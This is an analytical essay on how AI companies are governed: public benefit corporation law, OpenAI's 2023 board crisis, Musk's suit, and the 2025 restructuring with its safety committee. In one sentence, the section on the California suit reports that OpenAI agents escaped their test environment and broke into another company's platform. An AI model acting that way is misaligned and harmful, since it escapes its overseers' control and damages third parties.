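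The people whose interests directors must consider can't sue under the statute unless they own enough shares. Someone who loses a job or savings because of an AI model is affected by the company, but under section 365 directors owe that person no duty on that basis. The ownership threshold also applies to "any other type of action", so on a plain reading even a state's attorney general would need to own shares to sue under the statute, though the attorney general could still act against a charity that controls the PBC.

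There is a decent argument for not letting outsiders sue. A large AI company affects almost everyone. If they could all sue, directors might face one case from artists who want a model withdrawn and another from patients who want it released sooner, and rivals could sue to delay a launch. Judges would end up making AI policy. But Delaware could have avoided most of these problems by letting a public official bring the claim.

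### PBCs in practice

Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, studied venture capitalists' investments in PBCs and found that the form was gaining acceptance as an investment that could earn a reasonable return. They thought, however, that PBC status might be only a secondary factor in the investors' decisions. The findings are encouraging for founders who want to raise money, but they may also mean that investors don't expect the duty to cost them much.

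Dorff and colleagues expected PBC investment to stay mostly in small, new firms for some time. Anthropic's share sale has made that forecast out of date, but the other listed PBCs are much smaller. They include the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). Veeva went public as a conventional company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, so shareholders will sometimes choose the form for a company that is already listed. None of these companies is a good guide to what an AI developer would do, because a business such as selling glasses rarely involves a choice between profit and public safety.

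Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Other experts in the story said Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Unlike profit, which is easy to measure, the long-term benefit of humanity has no agreed measure.

*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, an empirical study, concludes that limits in the statute's default rules "undermine their commitment value". A company can bind itself more tightly by writing stricter terms into its charter, as OpenAI did with a clause requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

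### How xAI joined and left

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes its purpose as having a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada's rules were stricter on paper than Delaware's. According to The Decoder, xAI had to get an outside assessment every year and publish a report on its public impact.

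In May 2024 xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he had accused of abandoning its mission to benefit humanity. The press did not report xAI's change until the following year. After merging with SpaceX, the company took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

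The xAI case shows that a company can give up its public duties without the public hearing about it for months. Founders who control the shareholder vote can treat PBC status as revocable. But this is one case, from another state, and xAI might have built and released the same models if it had kept the status.

### A suit from outside

People who can't sue under the PBC statute have to use another law. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

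The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and they don't need to own shares to use it. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, and can ask for an order to stop it or for the return of money, but not for damages. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court accepted that staff time an organisation diverts to counter a practice can count as such a loss, which helps campaign groups. The attorney general and some local prosecutors can use the same law without showing a loss.

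The complaint begins with the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's platform. It argues that AI developers have no realistic plan to prevent further harm, and it relies heavily on the developers' own warnings. Dario Amodei has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs call several practices unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

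In a suit under the PBC statute, those warnings might help the directors, because they suggest that the board knew about the risks and was therefore informed. In the California case, the plaintiffs use the same warnings as evidence against the companies.

A company can face this claim whether or not it is a PBC. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, and the plaintiffs sued them under the same law as Anthropic and OpenAI. The plaintiffs also had no realistic way to use the PBC statute against Anthropic. Its shares began trading a week after the suit, so when they sued, they would have needed to own 2% of the company rather than $2 million worth of its shares.

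The plaintiffs probably have little chance of winning. They are asking one state judge to halt an entire industry's most advanced work, although Congress has passed no law against it. A narrower order, such as one requiring certain tests before a release, would be easier to defend and would still give outsiders more than they can get from PBC law.

### Willing and unwilling directors

The form does give directors who want to put safety first more legal room to do so. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example when he spoke to the Associated Press. Musk's offer was so far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached their duties, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on users and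 turned him down.

eBay, a minority shareholder in the classified-advertising site Craigslist, challenged a takeover defence that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had adopted partly to protect its community-minded culture. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down the defence, holding that under ordinary company law, directors of a for-profit company can't defend a culture for its own sake if doing so doesn't serve the shareholders.

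The directors of an AI company that is a PBC could turn down the $10 billion release and record the real reason in their minutes, instead of citing lawsuits and reputation. The value of this freedom is debatable, since ordinary directors already have a lot of discretion when nobody is trying to buy the company, and the founders' votes protect Anthropic from a hostile takeover. But timid directors can use fear of shareholder lawsuits as an excuse, which is much harder for a PBC board to do.

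*A Strong First Step* (2026), an essay that favours the form, expects boards that "take their balancing duties seriously" to consider all the costs and benefits of each decision. That may well be true, but it doesn't address boards that don't take those duties seriously. The same rule protects cautious and reckless boards, provided that their directors inform themselves, have no conflict of interest, and avoid decisions that no sensible person would make.

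In a 2019 summary of their research, Dorff and colleagues wrote that PBC law permits directors to consider purposes other than profit, while their 2021 article says that it requires them to consider other people's interests. Both descriptions are accurate, because directors have to consider those interests but can decide how much weight to give them.

The law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon go further, arguing that because the 2020 amendments made it easier for shareholders to abandon the form, it is unclear what value the statute adds and whether its benefits can survive in a listed company. Anthropic's founders seem to have had similar doubts from the start. Morley and colleagues, the company's outside lawyers, wrote that the PBC form "allows" a board to pursue profit and the mission together, and that the company wanted a structure that would commit it to safety. Anthropic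 added the Long-Term Benefit Trust for that purpose.

An unwilling director may still mean well. Kreps described "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley where people sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity. A director who believes this could approve almost any release with a clear conscience, and a court would have little reason under PBC law to interfere.

The benefit corporation form can't make a reluctant director more cautious, as its critics say, but its defenders are right that it helps directors who already want to be. The statute doesn't change who elects the board, so whether a PBC gets cautious directors depends on who holds the votes.

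## OpenAI's charity board and the dismissal of November 2023

Until October 2025, the directors of a charity controlled all of OpenAI's business and chose their own successors, without a shareholder vote. In November 2023 they used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

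### A charity on top of a business

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, and Musk gave it $38 million in its first years. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a top human player at a video game, and the founders concluded they would need "a big computer" to get much further. They discussed for-profit structures that could pay for one. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 9* (2026), Sutskever later testified that Musk didn't object to a for-profit but insisted on control and most of the economic interest. The founders couldn't agree, and Musk left the board in early 2018.

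In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a partnership that could raise money from investors and give staff something like shares. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. The charity's board controlled the partnership, and investors and staff agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. These rules were stricter about directors' financial interests than Delaware's benefit corporation law, under which a director who owns shares normally still counts as disinterested.

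The cap limited what each investor could receive. For the first round it was 100 times the investment, and anything above that went to the charity. Suppose an investor put in $10 million and had a claim to a hypothetical 1% of all payouts. The cap would be $1 billion, and the investor would reach it once total payouts came to $100 billion. If payouts came to $300 billion, an uncapped 1% would be worth $3 billion. The investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would get the other $2 billion.

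This investor has the same incentives as any other 1% owner until their returns reach the cap. After that, a risky release earns them nothing more, so they have no financial reason to accept the harm. But a cap of 100 times the investment does little to restrain anyone while the company is far from reaching it. The charity's interest also changes at the cap, because it starts to collect the money that investors give up.

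With a lower cap of five times, the same investor would stop gaining sooner, once payouts reached $5 billion. OpenAI negotiated the later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", according to the blog post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Microsoft invested in July 2019 and was not part of the first round (Fortune, 2019), so the well-known cap of 100 times never applied to it.

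On paper, the board was about as strong a guardian as any AI company has had. It could dismiss the chief executive, choose new directors and refuse to license the technology. Investors could not vote to replace it, and after signing those papers they would have had a weak case against directors who gave up profit for the mission. The independent directors held no equity. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that the organisation had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reported. She added that this depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

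The board had legal power over OpenAI, but OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computers. Through deals in 2019, 2021 and 2023, Microsoft invested $13 billion and built supercomputers for OpenAI. In return it got a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and a say in "major decisions" that affected its use of the technology. The licence was meant to exclude artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of valuable work better than people.

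After the 2019 deal with Microsoft, members of Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI thought Microsoft had received more access than Altman had described to them, according to Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, as retold in China Entrepreneur magazine's *How Did a CEO Dismissed for "Lack of Trust" Return to the Board?* (2026). Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic.

### From the dismissal to the return

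By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever's vote was decisive, because the board would have split three to three if he had sided with Altman and Brockman.

Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). At other directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of the material reportedly came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer (Field, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, 2026). On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo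 and McCauley signed the document that dismissed Altman.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was being dismissed, and the board announced the decision. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), the directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay at the company. He quit the same day, and The Information reported three more departures, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

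Microsoft had no warning of the dismissal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he should have had a call beforehand because Microsoft was the largest investor, and described the episode as "amateur city, as far as I was concerned". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors about their reasons.

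By Saturday 18 November, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company that could take in OpenAI's employees, according to internal documents described in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Sutskever confirmed in court that some OpenAI directors explored a merger with Anthropic after the dismissal, according to Arise News' *Ex-OpenAI scientist says he spent year gathering evidence against Altman*. McCauley said the board was hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup".

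Altman believed that weekend that the directors wanted him back, but on Sunday 19 November they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, and said they stood by their decision to dismiss Altman. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and the next morning. When he asked at about 2.30 am whether things were going well or badly, she answered, "Directionally very bad." She also told him the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

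On Monday 20 November, OpenAI employees published an open letter telling the directors to resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman, or the signatories might leave for Microsoft. They wrote that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees" (Data Center Dynamics, *Majority of OpenAI employees say they'll quit and join Microsoft*). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was genuine. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed, although he was still on the board.

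The signatories also alleged that the board had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with the mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). That is defensible under charity law, because a charity set up to benefit humanity has no duty to keep a particular business running. But it was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on the business.

Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from employees, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. When the sale went through in February 2024, an employee whose shares had been worth $1 million a year earlier could sell them for about $2.8 million, ignoring any dilution.

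On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy the company. "It was a Hail Mary," he said. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft had no right to appoint any of them, but the jury in 2026 saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed new board members. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

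### The outside review and the later testimony

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the old directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors' public statement had described their reasons accurately, but that the directors had rushed, without warning any of the important people outside the board or giving Altman a chance to respond.

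WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024. The second finding is weak support for Altman, and the first is more important because it means the directors were free to dismiss him. Taylor, by then the chairman, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen some of the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). OpenAI never released the full report, so outsiders can't check the summary against the evidence.

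Testimony given two years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI complicates the finding about safety. Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". The alleged lies and omissions concerned OpenAI's safety processes, Altman's stake in the company's start-up fund, and product releases including ChatGPT, according to Field. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman still attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice.

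WilmerHale's account and the directors' testimony are reasonably consistent if the directors were worried about whether they would find out when a product was dangerous, rather than about any one product. A board that can't trust what managers tell it about safety tests can't provide the oversight the structure was designed for, even if every model released so far has been harmless.

Toner testified that complaints from Murati and Sutskever had added materially to the directors' own concerns, although Murati had looked like one of Altman's most loyal supporters in November 2023. Murati then seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part, according to Toner, who said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Phoenix Technology's *Former OpenAI CTO Recalls Altman's Dismissal* (2026) reported that Murati gave a different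 explanation at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, saying OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't moved quickly to bring Altman back. She also described her complaints about him as "completely management related".

### Musk's suit over the charity's assets

Musk sued in August 2024. He claimed that he had given $38 million to a charity, and that Altman and Brockman had turned the charity into a business that enriched insiders and Microsoft. His legal claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the OpenAI Foundation, remove Altman and Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit company.

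Some of the money at issue was in private hands. Brockman acknowledged in court that he held about $30 billion in OpenAI shares, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient must use it for that purpose. An ordinary donation to a charity may not create one. The charity must still follow its own stated purposes, but normally the attorney general enforces that, not the donor. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, argued that Musk gave his money without conditions and therefore "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, 2026).

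Musk's own record complicated his case. In 2017 he had been open to a for-profit structure if he controlled it. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt confronted him with earlier testimony that OpenAI wasn't breaking its promises as long as it capped investors' profits. Musk replied that it depended on how high the cap was, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). That is a fair point about caps, but it makes it harder to say exactly when the alleged betrayal happened.

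Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who charged $1,500 an hour. He testified that the charity had given up significant value in Microsoft's 2023 investment and again in the 2025 reorganisation, without properly assessing what it got in return. Microsoft's lawyer pointed out that the charity's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more. Both were arguing about the charity's wealth, which is a separate matter from its control over the work it was founded to do, since a charity can lose that control even if it gets a good price for its assets.

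The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had sued too late. They found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

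The jurors stopped at the first question on their form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). So nobody has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, or whether a charity breaches such a trust by moving its staff and technology into a company that investors partly own. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors also didn't consider whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, though the judge suggested that he would have a hard time.

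The three-year time limit is a serious obstacle for any donor whose charity changes gradually. If a donor had learned in March 2019 that OpenAI was taking on investors, and a court had counted from then, the deadline would have been March 2022. That was eight months before the release of ChatGPT and well before Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The donor would have had to sue while the business was small and the caps on investors' returns still looked like a reasonable compromise.

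The case also didn't test whether a court would stop a charity from building something dangerous. Gonzalez Rogers told both sides to leave AI's dangers to humanity out of the case, saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

### Why the board lost

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but then gave in without a court overturning their decision. The three main explanations for why they gave in have different implications for anyone designing a new oversight body.

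One interpretation is that the dismissal wasn't about safety. WilmerHale's findings, Murati's description of her complaints and Nadella's suspicion that "jealousies" played a part all support this. If so, November 2023 was a poor test of whether a guardian can stop a dangerous model. Employees who believed in the mission had no particular reason to side with the board, and they might behave differently if directors could show them a failed safety test. In that case, later designs should tie the guardian's power to specific safety questions, with thresholds known to everyone in advance.

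The directors did not give staff a safety reason for dismissing Sam Altman, but their complaint was about information they needed to oversee safety. A clearer safety reason probably would not have changed the result. Rosie Campbell worked on AI safety at OpenAI and still signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return. She told the jury she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a trial report on the website Sarkari Forms.

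Another explanation is that the board made its case badly. The directors had a 52-page memo but published only a few vague sentences. They appointed an interim chief executive who wouldn't defend them, replaced her within two days, and gave their biggest investor no clear explanation. Better preparation could have helped a lot. If Murati had told her colleagues what she had told the directors, some of them would probably have waited before signing.

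On this account, a similar board could win next time if it had its own lawyers and investigators, a successor ready to take over, and an explanation it could publish on the first day. These are cheap compared with what an AI company spends on computers, and any guardian should have them. But Nadella heard much more about the directors' reasons during the trial and was still unconvinced, so a good explanation might not have won over the investor whose support the board needed.

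The best-supported explanation is that employees and Microsoft held what the company needed. Microsoft already supplied the computers and was now offering to hire the researchers. Nadella had once said of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them". He said in court that he had meant the technology, but the technology was what mattered here. If the staff had left, the charity would have had full control of a company with almost no employees.

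Microsoft's offer also meant that signing the letter carried little risk, since employees who signed would have a job whether or not the board met their demands. Refusing could leave them with worthless shares in a company that everyone else had left. Once most colleagues had signed, even an employee who thought the directors were right had good reason to sign, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how many people wanted Altman back.

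Money doesn't explain everyone's behaviour. Sutskever voted for the dismissal even though it put his stake at risk, which was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. The independent directors held out longest. They had no equity, and so lacked the interest in profit that the structure was meant to check, but they still gave in because they depended on people who had that interest.

If this explanation is correct, changing who elects the board won't be enough to protect the next one. The directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if they dismissed a founder, since Anthropic's staff own shares and Amazon and Google supply its computing. A company would protect its board better by buying computing from several suppliers, none of which could replace the company on its own, forbidding suppliers from hiring its staff during a dispute, and paying staff less in shares.

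It would also help to give the guardian smaller powers that it can use with less risk of a staff revolt. Employees may fear for everything they have in the company when a board dismisses a popular chief executive, whereas holding back a model for a month leaves them with their jobs and most of the value of their shares. OpenAI's safety committee has since asked for a delay at least twice without provoking a revolt, though staff might react to a year's delay much as they did to the dismissal.

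## OpenAI since October 2025: the foundation, its safety committee and the attorneys general

The charity kept legal control of OpenAI after Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, but in December 2024 the company proposed ending that control. It could do so only if the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where the charity is incorporated, did not object. Attorneys general protect charitable assets on the public's behalf, which gave them leverage that OpenAI's critics lacked. They used it to preserve some of the charity's powers but gave up others.

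### From the plan to the settlement

Under the December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run the business, while the charity funded charitable work in health care, education and science. The charity would have had only a minority shareholder's powers and a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The attorneys general would also have lost most of their authority over the business, because they supervise charities, and a charity can't be held responsible for the actions of a company it doesn't control.

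In April 2025 about 60 non-profits and labour groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene (Bloomberg Law, *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge*, 2025). They accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets be used for private profit, and wanted a full account of those assets before the restructuring went any further (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025).

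In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said the charity's board had decided this "after serious deliberation" and talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general. The Delaware account is probably closer to the truth, since OpenAI had originally planned to end the charity's control.

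OpenAI still wanted to remove the caps on investors' profits. Sam Altman argued that caps made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies", as quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Taylor (2025), the chairman of both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the charity now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the caps, the charity might have waited decades for its money or never received it.

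Apart from the cap of 100 times for its first investors, OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of the caps it removed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the charity got a fair price, but a rough sum shows what the answer depends on. Press reports in 2023 put the charity's direct share at about 2%. Suppose it would have received 2% of all payouts until the other holders reached their caps, at a total of C, and everything after that. If payouts eventually came to V, and V was more than C, the old arrangement would have given the charity

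0.02C + (V − C)

The new arrangement gives the charity 26% of whatever OpenAI pays out. This is better for the charity than the old arrangement if the total payout is less than about 1.32 times the combined caps, and worse if it is more. If the caps added up to $1 trillion and OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the charity would have received about $4 trillion under the old arrangement and would get $1.3 trillion under the new one, plus any extra shares. The charity therefore gave up the most in the future it was founded to prepare for, in which AGI makes one company extremely rich.

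The charity also gave up some control. OpenAI no longer reserves AGI for the charity to govern, and Microsoft's licence no longer excludes it. Not For Private Gain judged the final deal contrary to the charity's mission but much better than the first plan.

### What the California memorandum requires

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The day before, Bonta had agreed in writing not to object, subject to the conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

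The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain found in the company's charter that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's ordinary shares count in that vote, so if it used its 26% to back a director, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be voted against that director. The Foundation would then choose the successor, which makes a shareholder revolt unlikely. But the memorandum lets the Foundation's board give up the Class N shares, and several of the other protections would end if it did.

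The company also needs the Foundation's written consent to do any of six things:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of its charter that states the mission
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on directors, with exceptions for one existing class
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N.

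These consents stop the company from taking away the Foundation's control, but they give the Foundation no say in ordinary business, such as budgets, prices or military contracts.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a PBC's directors, who must balance profit against other things. In the earlier example of a release that earns $10 billion and does $50 billion of harm, OpenAI's board would have to ignore the $10 billion, which an ordinary PBC board could take into account.

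A director who wanted the release could still argue, within the rule, that the revenue would pay for research that benefits humanity, or that a less careful rival might otherwise get ahead. The clause therefore rules out the worst reason for a dangerous release, but directors may still be tempted to approve one. OpenAI also hasn't said where "safety and security" ends, which matters for the rule's scope. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission can easily conflict.

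The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remains a committee of the Foundation. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the model's risk is below the thresholds at which company policy would stop the release. The SSC's chair can't be a director of the company but may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same papers as the directors. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the SSC's authority.

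The memorandum doesn't spell out all of the SSC's powers. It refers to a resolution that the charity's board passed in September 2024, which OpenAI hasn't published, and to the contract, which OpenAI had to give to Bonta but not to the public.

A less noticed clause, which could matter just as much, requires the company to lend the Foundation whatever staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, the SSC could use this clause to have a team of OpenAI's engineers check the company's work.

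Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who did not sit on the company's board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board itself decides whether a director's outside interests compromise their independence.

The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of Class N, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can't veto these changes, but he can use the notice period to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and to go to court if their findings concern him. The period starts only when the notice includes all the material facts, which should discourage OpenAI from sending a vague one.

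The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking its terms. Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to it, so a campaign group that spots a breach would probably have to persuade Bonta to act.

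The agreement's first clause requires OpenAI to keep both headquarters in California, and its preamble emphasizes the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. California, like any government that taxes a company, has an interest in OpenAI's growth, and it wrote that interest into an agreement meant to protect a charity. This doesn't show that Bonta's office went easy on OpenAI, but an attorney general has something to lose if an important local employer leaves.

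### What Delaware secured

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Her conditions largely match California's: the Foundation's power over the board, the mission-only rule, the SSC's power to halt releases, the extra director, and advance notice of major changes. The Delaware Department of Justice also lists the Foundation's access to the company's research, models and staff.

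Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", so an official elected in a state of about a million people represents everyone. This is odd, but without it the beneficiaries would have no representative. Having two attorneys general also helps, because a successor in one state might lose interest.

### A controlling charity with $167 billion at stake

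The Foundation controls OpenAI through its Class N rights, but its wealth comes from ordinary shares and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. These interests were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to OpenAI's tax filing. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that this made the Foundation the richest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation. Its 26% stake may have shrunk after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain calculates that the Foundation would hold 22.3% if all of that money bought new shares. Dilution reduces the Foundation's share of future profits but does not affect its Class N rights.

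The Foundation's 2025 grants, about $41 million, were about 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had held its stake for only two months. IT之家 reported that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to December 2026 and paid out several hundred million. American law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year, which for the Foundation would be over $8 billion, but Not For Private Gain notes that it doesn't have to meet that standard. The Foundation has also promised $25 billion, without a timetable, for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks.

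A practical reason for the slow start is that the Foundation's wealth is mostly on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out. OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so dividends are unlikely to fund many grants before then. For now, the Foundation can give away billions only if somebody will buy its shares or lend against them. A safety scandal that halved OpenAI's value would also halve what the Foundation could spend on medical research.

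The warrant gives the Foundation a different incentive. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and pays more the higher the price is above that. The company was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, so the target is roughly $5 trillion, ignoring new shares. In a hypothetical case, a cautious plan would make each share worth exactly nine times as much, while a risky plan would have an even chance of making it worth either 14 times or twice as much. The risky plan averages eight times, so an ordinary shareholder who cared about the average would choose the cautious one. But the warrant would pay nothing under the cautious plan and have an even chance of paying out under the risky one.

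Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could make the SSC favour speed. The concern is reasonable, but the warrant accounted for only $26.8 billion of the $167 billion, and the rest is ordinary shares, which lose value when a gamble fails. The Foundation as a whole has the interests of a very large shareholder, with a slightly greater incentive to take risks.

The Foundation could remove most of this conflict by selling its shares. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary written with Orson Aguilar, points out that Class N would let the Foundation sell its whole stake and still control the board. They present this as a risk that investors should know about before OpenAI sells shares to the public. For everyone else it looks more like an opportunity, because a charity that had put its money into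 government bonds could halt a release without losing money.

Selling its ordinary shares would make it easier for investors to remove a director, though. Removal takes two-thirds of all shares, and investors other than the Foundation now hold 74%. If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, investors would hold 100%, but they still couldn't choose the replacement. The Foundation might also get a bad price if it sold quickly, and critics already doubt that it received enough shares. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that Bracy and Aguilar belong to, has asked Bonta for an independent valuation, according to the Economic Security Project.

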